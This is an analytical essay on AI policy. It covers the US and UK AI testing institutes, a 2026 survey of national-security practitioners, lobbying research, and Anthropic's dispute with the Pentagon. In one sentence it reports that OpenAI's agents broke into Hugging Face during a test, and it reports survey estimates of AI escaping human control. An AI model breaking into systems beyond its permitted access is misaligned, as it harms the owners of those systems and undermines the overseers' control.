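In November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, the US AI Safety Institute announced a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, a notice from NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, lists the founding members as the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Their experts were to test AI models together for dangers such as help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

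Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". TRAINS kept its name and grew to more than ten agencies by May 2026. That month CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers could see what the models could do.

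Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the institute has done better than CAISI. Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both list flaws the British institute found in their 2026 models, but none that CAISI found. The institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its recent interim director came from GCHQ, so a background in intelligence apparently does not prevent someone from running a respected testing body.

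Civil harms did get less attention, however. When the British government announced the new name, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the United States, NIST also renamed the consortium of companies and universities that had advised the institute, and gave it six working groups. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, the group with "bias" in its title will help intelligence analysts use language models, working with the intelligence agencies' research arm on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. Another group covers AI's risks and impacts more generally. Still, both institutes are less likely than before to help someone worried about an unfair welfare algorithm.

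Testing continues, but it has also been weakened. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in November it still had no permanent head. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) fear that the White House could alter or mute its findings to please the technology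 industry. If so, commercial pressure would be as much to blame for the secrecy as security thinking.

The word "security" probably made the work easier for Republicans to accept, but it is hard to know how much it helped. TRAINS lasted, and its subjects are the ones both administrations kept, but companies also wanted testing. Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main contact in government, and OpenAI later asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. There is also no comparable American institute that kept the old label and a civil-harms agenda, so the effect of the security label can't be tested by comparison.

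### Who answered the 2026 survey

The best direct evidence of what individual officials believe is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the think tank whose nuclear committee includes Rebecca Hersman. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It offered $150 to each person who finished the questionnaire of more than 70 questions. Sixteen people answered in an interview.

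They have the kind of background AI organisations look for when hiring. About 87 per cent had worked or still worked in the US government. Their median service was ten years, and nearly a quarter had served 20 years or more. Among them, 47 per cent had worked at the Defense Department, 36 per cent at the State Department, 33 per cent in the Executive Office of the President and 21 per cent in intelligence. The group included former under secretaries and retired generals.

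But 93 per cent of IST's respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55 per cent named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise. The sample would therefore include few security officials who had never thought about AI, the group critics have most reason to worry about. IST also did not ask the same questions of a comparison group, such as AI engineers or civil rights lawyers, so the survey cannot show whether a security career produced the respondents' opinions or whether anyone who follows AI closely would share them.

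The survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely. The acknowledgements include one of its staff, who also spoke at the launch. IST says that its funders do not determine its conclusions. Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in collecting expert predictions and advised on the questions. These are safeguards against tampering with the answers, but a sponsor's interests can still affect the choice of questions.

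### Rivals and cooperation

When respondents ranked the three greatest AI threats to US national security, 72 per cent included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation was included by 51 per cent, and weaknesses in the security of AI systems by 39 per cent. The same share included people gradually ceding decisions to AI, a threat that does not depend on an adversary.

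This ranking can't show whether respondents neglect civil harms, because the question was about national security. AI specialists worry about the same areas. In an MIT-led survey that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, 272 international AI experts placed information and national security among the three sectors most vulnerable to AI over the next five years.

Contrary to the stereotype, respondents tended to favour cooperation. Some 61 per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms-control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10 per cent were opposed. Of the diplomatic risks listed, the lack of international norms for military AI worried them most. On the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development, 32 per cent leaned towards safety, 29 per cent leaned towards speed, and 38 per cent chose a balance. They were less confident that cooperation would work, rating international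 coordination the least effective of the listed ways to prevent a catastrophe.

One result does support the complaint about civil harms. The survey gave respondents a list of AI uses and asked which ones governments should rule out. Of those surveyed, 96 per cent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70 per cent would bar AI from starting military actions that could lead to war between states. Mass surveillance, the use most likely to affect ordinary citizens, came last, though a majority (52 per cent) still wanted it ruled out. IST did not survey civil rights lawyers, who might have given quite different answers.

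### Timelines and the risk of losing control

Respondents' median guess for the arrival of "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain, was 2032, and 80 per cent expected them by 2035. The median guess for superintelligence was 2038, though 20 people said it would never happen.

Forecasters have given similar dates. In July 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus showed 2028 for "weakly general" AI, a fairly low bar, and October 2032 for a more demanding version. AI researchers gave a later date when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That bar is higher than IST's, and the researchers answered more than two years earlier, so the 15-year gap doesn't show that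 security professionals expect advanced AI too soon.

IST also asked for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent, but answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 per cent. IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreported this as 33 per cent of respondents expecting AI to escape human control. Someone who answers "33 per cent" thinks that humans will probably stay in control. At the launch event, the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, went further and called respondents "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control, according to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the median does not support that either.

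Most of them did not equate losing control with mass death. About a quarter saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1 per cent. The AI researchers Grace surveyed gave a higher median estimate, 5 per cent, for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. That question was broader and had no 50-year limit, which could account for much of the difference. Even so, these results show little sign that a security background makes people exaggerate the worst case.

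Respondents then said how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35 per cent, said less than 1 per cent, while 12 per cent would accept a risk of 20 per cent or more. Another 24 per cent felt too uncertain to name a limit. In the report's foreword, Jack Shanahan, the retired general, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, write that a majority already put the risk at or above their own limit. That majority is 61 per cent of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 of all 111 respondents. Some of those 34 chose the same range for both, such as 1 to 5 per cent, and may consider the risk acceptable. Of the 56, 45 per cent clearly put the risk above their limit.

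The numbers also warrant some caution. For the AGI forecasts, each respondent named an early, a middle and a late year, but 17 of the 111 put the years in an impossible order and two more reversed them. Opinions may also have changed since the survey, which closed just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

### Support for binding rules

The press release also claims that 93 per cent of respondents favoured mandatory regulation of AI's cybersecurity risks. Only the 42 people who chose to take the cybersecurity section answered this question, and 93 per cent of them endorsed some kind of standard. Of those 42, 36 per cent preferred a mix of federal minimum standards and rules for each industry, 31 per cent preferred standards for each industry alone, and 26 per cent, or about 11 people, chose mandatory federal requirements across all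 industries. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported the split and did not repeat the press release's claim.

Support for binding rules is probably well above 26 per cent, because the mixed approach and the industry standards could both be compulsory. In the same section, 85 per cent wanted oversight in place before AI systems could carry out advanced cyber tasks by themselves. These answers are evidence against the idea that security people simply want AI companies left free to beat China. They don't show what the same people think about rules on other uses of AI, for example in hiring or policing.

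### What officials know about the technology

Insiders provide the strongest support for the complaint about ignorance. Respondents described "lack of technical expertise among senior officials" and a policy community that could not tell promotion from technical fact. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Many said their colleagues underestimated how fast AI was improving. Others thought officials overestimated what current models could do and underestimated how hard it would be to fit them into military equipment.

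Respondents gave these answers when asked for the most significant gap in the national-security community's understanding of AI. The question assumes that a gap exists, and the report seldom gives the number of people who made each point. The respondents were also mostly describing other people's understanding. Most said they used AI tools several times a week and knew the advanced concepts, but IST did not test their knowledge.

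Security specialists and technical specialists can also judge the same risk differently. Of the 25 people who answered the section on chemical and biological weapons, 33 per cent said that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of bioweapons, and another 37 per cent expected it to within two or three years. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who advised on the survey, said at the launch event that she rarely finds such agreement among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. The difference may arise because security specialists know more about what attackers want, or because they know less about how often experiments fail. Several respondents raised the practical difficulties themselves, arguing that growing, storing and spreading a pathogen is much harder than designing one.

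Some respondents feared that officials who cannot assess AI themselves would depend on the companies that sell it, which can lead to regulatory capture. An adviser without technical training has the same problem unless she works with people who have that training. The Frontier Security Institute, whose leaders have little experience of building AI, can at least call on researchers at its parent organisation.

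However, the government doesn't always listen to its own technical experts. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) notes that the civilian cybersecurity agency is absent from the administration's latest AI security project. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June takedown, but the results had little influence on the decision.

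## Whether insiders' value lies in knowledge or in contacts

A former official brings an AI organisation knowledge of government and contacts there, and the knowledge stays useful longer. If she knows how the Commerce Department clears a rule, she can use that for years, because the procedure changes slowly, and she can teach it to her colleagues. Her contacts lose most of their use when they leave office, and she can't easily pass them on.

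The objection about access also depends on whether organisations are paying for knowledge or for contacts. A group with little money can learn procedure from a guidebook, a fellowship or a retired civil servant, but it can't acquire an old friendship with a senator's chief of staff in the same way. The time the chief of staff spends with old friends is also unavailable to other people.

Lobbyists who have worked in government tend to attribute their value to knowledge. *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, by Dwidar and Thomas, cites a survey that John Heinz and colleagues published in 1993, in which nearly 90 per cent of these lobbyists said their government jobs had given them inside knowledge of how officials make policy, and about 70 per cent said the jobs had added to their expertise on issues. But lobbyists may overstate the importance of knowledge because it sounds more respectable than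 contacts, so their answers should be compared with what clients pay for.

### When a senator leaves office

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) studied congressional aides who had become lobbyists. The *American Economic Review* published the paper in 2012, and later research usually starts from it. American lobbying firms must report what each client pays them and which lobbyists work on the account. The economists matched these reports for 1998 to 2008 with records of who had worked for which member of Congress, then looked at how lobbyists' revenue changed when their former bosses left Congress.

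During those years, 88 of the lobbyists lost a senator and 145 lost a member of the House. About half of the departures were retirements, and election defeats were the next most common cause. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues compared each lobbyist's revenue with her own earlier revenue and with the revenue of other former aides from the same party and chamber whose bosses were still in office. This kept them from mistaking a bad year for all Republicans, for example, for the effect of losing one Republican senator.

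Revenue fell by 24 per cent on average when the senator left, and it had not been falling beforehand. The drop came within the first six months, and three years later revenue was still about 20 per cent lower.

Losing a House member made no clear difference on average, but committee membership mattered a great deal. Lobbyists lost 36 per cent of their revenue if the departing senator sat on the Finance Committee, 31 per cent if he sat on Appropriations, and 35 per cent if a departing House member sat on Ways and Means, which writes tax law. Those whose former boss sat on neither of the chamber's main money committees had no detectable loss. A lobbyist's general understanding of Congress does not change when her senator retires, whatever his committee, so this pattern is hard to explain without contacts.

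However, a long-serving aide also loses the use of some knowledge when her senator retires, such as what he will sign, which arguments annoy him and who in the office really decides. The 24 per cent therefore measures the combined value of the relationship and this knowledge, and the data can't separate them.

### What the other 76 per cent pays for

Take an invented lobbyist, once a Senate aide, whose contracts bring in $500,000 a year. This is not her salary. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues credit each lobbyist with the full value of every contract that lists her name, even if four people share the work. Her senator retires, and if she is average her revenue falls by $120,000, to $380,000. (For the median former aide in the data, with $760,000 a year, the loss is about $182,000.)

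Clients who pay the remaining $380,000 are paying for something besides her tie to one serving senator, but not necessarily for her knowledge. She may know a dozen other senators and a hundred aides, and the study counts none of those relationships. For this reason, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues think their estimate probably understates the total value of contacts. Former aides were also less likely to work as lobbyists at all after their senator left the Senate, so the revenue figures may omit some of those who lost most.

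Part of the $380,000 has nothing to do with government service. In the same data, lobbyists who had never worked in the federal government averaged about $683,000 a year, 44 per cent of the former aides' average of $1.55 million. At that ratio, an ordinary lobbyist would bring in about $220,000 of the invented lobbyist's revenue. This leaves $160,000, or 32 per cent of the original sum, for her other contacts, procedural knowledge, reputation and talent combined. The division is rough, because a few very large practices pull up the averages and because former aides may differ from other lobbyists in ways unrelated to their old jobs.

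Talent may account for much of insiders' value. Shepherd and You (2020), in *Exit Strategy*, found that members of Congress got more legislative work done when they employed staff who later became lobbyists, especially in those staffers' final terms. Lobbying firms may be picking the ablest aides, or aides who want to leave may work harder to be noticed. Either way, an organisation that hired a less able person from the same post would get less for its money.

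### Contacts against expertise

Subtraction can't show how much knowledge is worth, so Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) tried to measure knowledge directly. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* covered about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. It counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if she had given money to his campaign, and as a specialist if her work focused on a narrow range of issues.

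They also found that when a member of Congress changed committees, for example from health to defence, lobbyists who had donated to him tended to start lobbying on the new subject. This happened only when the lobbyist and the politician belonged to the same party, and it was more common among lobbyists who weren't specialists. Lobbyists who change subject to follow a politician are probably not being hired for their knowledge of the new subject.

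Lobbying fees also suggest that clients value contacts more than knowledge. Bertrand and colleagues analysed about 191,000 reports filed by outside lobbying firms. Clients paid 8 to 10 per cent more when the team included someone with a relevant connection, and 3 to 5 per cent more when it included a relevant specialist. On an average report, worth $63,200, the connection added roughly $5,000 to $6,300 and the specialist $1,900 to $3,200. Bertrand and colleagues then used lobbyists who had worked in changing teams to estimate what each individual added. The premium for connections remained, but the one for specialists disappeared.

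Specialists did no better when their issue became busy, such as when Congress was considering a big bill, because other lobbyists started working on it too. The value of party contacts, by contrast, rose and fell with elections. In the first year of George W. Bush's second term, when Republicans held both the White House and Congress, lobbyists with Republican ties brought in up to 30 per cent more than those with Democratic ties.

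A low price doesn't show that expertise is useless, though. Prices reflect scarcity, and a client who needs an expert can borrow one from a university or from its own engineering department. Bertrand and colleagues found signs that politicians want expertise. Among the non-specialists connected to a typical politician, 17 per cent belonged to the other party, and the share was about 9 percentage points higher among specialists. In economic models of advice, a politician learns more from advisers with opposite biases, because each risks being contradicted by the other. If lobbying were only an exchange of favours, politicians would have no obvious reason to cross party lines more often for specialists.

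This result is encouraging for AI organisations that want a hearing from both parties, but it describes a small group. Of the lobbyists connected to a politician, only 7.6 per cent were specialists from the opposite party, while 59 per cent were non-specialists from the politician's own party.

Neither measure captures procedural knowledge. A generalist who spent ten years in the White House may know far better than a health policy specialist how departments settle a dispute over a draft. The closest measure is the premium for White House experience, which was 12 to 15 per cent even after Bertrand and colleagues accounted for connections and specialism. But the premium could also reflect former White House staff's standing, or contacts that don't show up in campaign donations.

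### Former colleagues, and lobbyists who return to government

Aides do much of the work in Congress, so a lobbyist's old colleagues may be worth more to her than her old boss. McCrain (2018) tested this idea in *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections*, which is also a chapter of his dissertation, *Labor Markets, Policymaking, and Representation in Congress* (2020). For each former aide who joined a lobbying firm between 2000 and 2016, he counted her former office colleagues who still worked in Congress during her first year as a lobbyist.

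Lobbyists with more of these ties brought in more money. An increase of one standard deviation in ties went with 18 per cent more revenue in the first year. In *Cashing In On Connections*, McCrain's summary of an earlier version, going from 70 ties to 128 predicted an extra $155,000. McCrain also looked at congressional offices that a lobbyist could reach only through a former colleague. Having enough of these was worth more than having worked for a serving senator.

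This evidence is weaker than that from departing senators, because it compares different people instead of following the same person before and after losing a contact. An aide who is clever and likeable will make more friends and, later, attract more clients. McCrain tried to control for skill, but skill is hard to measure.

Ties of this kind also weaken without an election, as staff leave Congress. McCrain's figures show that about 1,700 to 2,900 staff left each year from 2011 to 2017, and that 20 to 28 per cent of them went into lobbying or government relations. Staff seem to know that contacts are most valuable when recent. According to Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street*, some keep their salaries just below the level that would trigger a one-year ban on contacting their old employers.

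*Lobbyists into Government* (Egerod and McCrain, 2023) examines moves from lobbying into government. When a lobbyist takes a government job, her firm loses her skills and knowledge but gains a contact in government. If clients were paying mainly for what she knew, the firm's revenue should fall.

Egerod and McCrain identified 815 lobbyists who left 412 firms for government posts between 2001 and 2020. Their main estimate uses 142 of these departures and compares each firm with others that had the same record of connections over the previous three years but had not gained a new one. After a lobbyist left for government, the firm's revenue rose by about 36 per cent, or roughly $320,000 a year. The number of clients hardly changed, so the extra money came from existing clients, who were either paying higher rates or buying more of the firm's time.

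The firms' gain was clear only in the first year, and even then the margin of error is wide. After that, it was too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. The lobbyists who left for government were also slightly less productive than the colleagues who stayed, so their firms had less to lose. Firms that worked on many subjects gained too, which makes it less likely that a surge of interest in one field explains both a lobbyist's move into government and her firm's new business.

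Something similar may happen to a think tank when its researchers enter government. CSET presumably found it easier to get its reports read at the White House once its former staff were working on chip controls there. The study can't confirm this, since think tanks don't report revenue from lobbying clients.

### From revenue to results

Clients can misjudge what they are buying. A company whose tax break survives can't easily tell whether its lobbyist saved it or it would have survived anyway. Researchers therefore have to look at policies themselves to learn whether former officials change them.

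The best-known evidence is in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), in which Frank Baumgartner and co-authors followed 98 issues in Washington and recorded who got what they wanted. Dwidar and Thomas report that employing lobbyists who had recently held government posts was one of the most consistent signs of success. They also cite Todd Makse's finding that bills were more likely to pass when former members of Congress lobbied on them.

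Both findings are correlations. Groups that hire former officials tend to be established business and professional associations. These groups often want to keep a policy as it is, which is usually easier than changing it, so some of them would have won with any lobbyist. Former members may also prefer to work on bills that already have a good chance of passing.

Dwidar and Thomas studied federal agencies, where they expected former officials to be especially useful because the rules are so technical. They drew a random sample of 50 interest groups and collected every comment the groups had submitted on proposed rules from 2000 to 2016, a total of 1,849 comments on 1,674 proposed rules from 86 agencies. They also looked up the careers of the groups' 749 lobbyists and found that 418 had worked in the federal government.

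One paper found that groups with a larger share of former federal employees or former agency officials among their lobbyists were no more successful than others. The paper is a draft, so its figures may change.

### How the text comparison works

Dwidar and Thomas used plagiarism-detection software to measure the success of comments on proposed rules. After they removed words such as "the" and "of" and reduced the rest to their stems, the software searched the final rule for matching strings of at least six words and added up the words in them. Suppose a proposed rule requires exporters to report each sale within ten days, and a trade association suggests instead that "exporters may report sales together at the end of each calendar month". If the agency copies that sentence into the final rule, the matching words count toward the comment's score. The average comment had about 3,700 words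 and scored 176.

Comments often quote the proposed rule, and those quotations can reappear in the final rule even if the comments persuaded no one. Dwidar and Thomas therefore adjusted for the overlap between each comment and the proposal. They also worried about the passages in which an agency describes comments to answer them. They could remove these from 58 per cent of the rules, and doing so barely changed the scores.

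This method misses some kinds of influence. If the agency accepts monthly reporting but writes in its own words that "a single monthly filing will suffice", the association gets no credit. If it agrees to delete the reporting requirement, there is no new text to match. The software also skips anything that contains characters other than letters, so persuading an agency to change 10 days to 30 would add nothing to the score. In chip policy, the method would miss some of the most important changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the A800 gap in 2023 by dropping a condition about data rates, and a comment that had recommended doing so might have scored close to zero.

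The method also misses influence that comes before an agency publishes a proposal. By then, the agency has often spent months talking to selected outsiders, and people who used to work there are well placed to be among them. A group that gets its wording into the proposal has little left to ask for in a comment, a possibility Dwidar and Thomas raise themselves. They also had to leave out rules that agencies withdrew, though these were fewer than 2 per cent of the proposals. Their data could not include rules that lobbyists stopped before a proposal appeared.

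The data also doesn't show who wrote each comment. A group might employ five former officials as lobbyists but have a lawyer who has never worked in government write its comments. Only 49 of the 749 lobbyists came from federal agencies, so the test of agency experience is based on few people. Dwidar and Thomas conclude that hiring former agency employees "has no bearing" on success, but a result that is not statistically significant can't establish that. The sample may have been too small, or the measure too crude, to detect a modest effect.

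The content of a comment could well matter more than its author's connections. Longer comments did better, but that is poor evidence for this view, because a longer comment has more phrases that could match by chance.

### Why the results differ

Lobbyists' revenue can change without a matching change in the text of rules, because clients may be buying something else. According to Dwidar and Thomas's summary, *From the Halls of Congress to K Street* (Ban, Palmer and Schneer 2019) found that former congressional staff bring in more revenue when policy is uncertain. A well-connected lobbyist could earn her fee by telling clients about rules early, even if she never changes one. For example, a company that hears in March about a rule due in June has time to move its shipments or warn its investors.

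Congress and the agencies also treat strangers differently. A senator has no duty to read what an outsider sends him, so a friend in his office is valuable. Agencies have to answer significant comments, so they will at least read a good one from someone they have never heard of. Egerod and McCrain's results fit this explanation, since a new connection in Congress raised a firm's revenue by about 40 per cent and one in the executive branch raised it by about 20 per cent.

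The null result may therefore not apply to chip controls, which BIS can issue without taking comments first. An outsider who wants to influence the text may need someone at the bureau who will take their call. In that respect, lobbying on export controls is more like lobbying Congress than like lobbying on the rules in Dwidar and Thomas's sample.

### How far this applies to nonprofit advisers

Most of this research concerns people quite unlike the advisers AI organisations hire. All the revenue figures come from lobbying firms that work for outside clients, so they exclude lobbyists who work directly for one organisation, as a nonprofit's policy director would, and anyone who advises without registering. Dwidar and Thomas included in-house lobbyists, but their sample of 50 groups contained no think tanks or charitable foundations.

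Researchers have most closely studied contacts in Congress, but national-security recruits mostly come from the executive branch. Lobbyists lost the most when members who wrote tax law or spending bills left Congress. In Blanes i Vidal and colleagues' data, lobbyists who had worked in government outside Congress averaged $1.1 million a year, compared with $1.55 million for former congressional aides. The economists suggest that people from agencies may depend less on contacts and more on expertise, though they did not test this. No study here examines retired generals, diplomats or intelligence analysts separately.

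Nonprofits and companies also use advisers for different purposes. A drug company may want ten minutes with a senator to ask for one clause in a bill. An AI safety organisation more often wants to help an office that already agrees with it and is short of time. Political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that much lobbying works this way, with lobbyists seldom changing minds and mostly doing research and drafting for politicians who share their aims. An adviser doing this work needs a good enough contact in the office for it to trust her draft, but the quality of the draft depends on what she knows.

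Knowledge therefore probably counts for more in a nonprofit adviser than in a paid lobbyist, though nobody has measured this. Contacts probably matter in both jobs, and they should fade in both, because officials leave government regardless of who pays the adviser.

None of the Frontier Security Institute's fellows lists a job in Congress, so they are unlikely to have many of the contacts that clients have paid most for. They have contacts in the agencies, but the one direct comparison suggests that an agency connection is worth about half as much as a congressional one. They also have years of procedural knowledge, whose monetary value no study has measured.

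## Whether insiders have changed AI rules

Lobbying fees measure what clients will pay for a former official, but AI organisations that hire one usually want a rule changed. Insiders probably affected the timing and reach of the 2022 chip export controls. The evidence on whether they have had a similar effect elsewhere comes from three cases: Joe Biden's executive order on AI, the British government's AI taskforce, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Several AI laws on which national-security people had little influence provide a comparison.

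### The executive order of October 2023

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It gave agencies many tasks, on subjects from biological weapons to housing discrimination, but few of its provisions bound companies directly. The main one relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

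Jason Matheny, RAND's president, previously worked on technology and national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022. In October 2023, he told RAND staff that their analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. In December, Politico reported that people at RAND had also helped draft the executive action.

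Matheny was talking to his own employees, and "informed" can mean supplying anything from a clause to background reading. His public proposals are better evidence. In April 2023 he told a Senate armed services subcommittee that the government should use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters and training runs. Six months later the order used the same law to require the same two kinds of report. He also wanted cloud providers to check who their customers were, and the order told Commerce to propose such a rule for foreign customers. His proposals match the order more closely than any one person's proposals on record match the 2022 chip rule.

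This still doesn't prove that Matheny's testimony led to the law, because academics and AI companies were also proposing that year to report or license the largest models. An official who had never read his testimony could have proposed the same law.

Biden would almost certainly have issued an order even without RAND. ChatGPT had made AI a political issue, and in July the White House obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies and said an order was coming. Ben Buchanan, another former CSET researcher, was already advising on AI inside the White House. If RAND had any influence, it was probably on the reporting duty and the cloud rule. The parts on civil rights and workers followed earlier White House work, and there is no sign that RAND shaped them.

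Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after he took office, and the reporting duty ended with it. Commerce had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make developers report every quarter but never issued the final version. A president can adopt an executive order quickly because Congress doesn't have to agree, and the next president can cancel it just as quickly.

Some of the work outlasted the order. The testing institute that Commerce set up to carry out part of it still exists, though the Trump administration has weakened it. Trump's budget office kept the requirement that agencies appoint chief AI officers. California law now defines a frontier model using the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, in nearly the same words. If RAND did help base the order's reporting requirement on computing power, its most lasting effect may be on that state law.

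### Britain's taskforce

The British government announced its AI taskforce in April 2023 and gave it £100 million. In a September progress report, it called the taskforce a "startup inside government" and named seven new members of its advisory board. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* lists all seven, and three of them held senior security posts at the time. They were Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security, who had earlier been a technology investor.

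AI organisations usually hire former national-security officials, but Keast-Butler and her colleagues were still in office, so they could lend staff and secret intelligence as well as give advice. The other new members included two AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and a leading doctor. None of the seven came from a trade union or a civil rights group. In the same week, the Trades Union Congress launched its own AI taskforce to press for laws that protect workers.

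The board's members are publicly known, but their advice has not been made public. They can't have caused the government to create the taskforce, because it already had funding and a chairman, the investor Ian Hogarth, when they joined. They may have steered it towards focusing on cyber attacks and biological weapons, the two dangers the progress report highlighted. But AI researchers were already worried about both, and the taskforce was hiring from the Center for AI Safety and similar groups.

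The insider who mattered most in those months may have been someone with no security background, the taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott. He had led the prime minister's domestic private office and, early in the pandemic, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team, and he knew how to get a decision out of Downing Street. By the government's count, the taskforce's AI researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier, ten times as much as 11 weeks earlier.

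Without the security officials, Britain would probably still have had a testing body with good researchers, but one with less access to what the intelligence agencies know about weapons. Its present name, the AI Security Institute, would also have suited it less.

Unlike Biden's order, the institute has survived a change of governing party. Its leadership changed again in 2026, when the interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete replaced him, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. De Zoete is a start-up founder who had advised the government on AI and helped set up the institute. The new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, has spent a decade across government departments. The two top jobs have therefore gone to people who know the centre of government better than the intelligence agencies.

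None of this produced a rule. The institute tests models because developers agree to it, and it has no power to stop a release.

### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon within months of forming its council of former officials, so its case is a good test of whether such advisers can protect an organisation.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

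The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the emails and meetings that followed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's side for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that if a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses, the forces cannot be sure what they can rely on.

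On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either name it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treats Anthropic as a danger, while the second treats it as essential to national security. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

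A deal may have been close even then. On 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed the two sides had come very close to an agreement. On 5 March, Michael announced that there were no active negotiations.

### Two laws and two rulings

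Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and each led to a different court.

The first, section 3252 of the defence code, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national-security system. Before using it, the secretary must consult procurement officials, state in writing that no milder measure would work, and notify Congress. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that no company had ever been publicly designated under this section.

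Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government backed away from this claim in court because Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Nothing in the record, including the memo, discussed milder measures. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had gone beyond what section 3252 allows. The department conceded procedural errors, which Lin found were not harmless.

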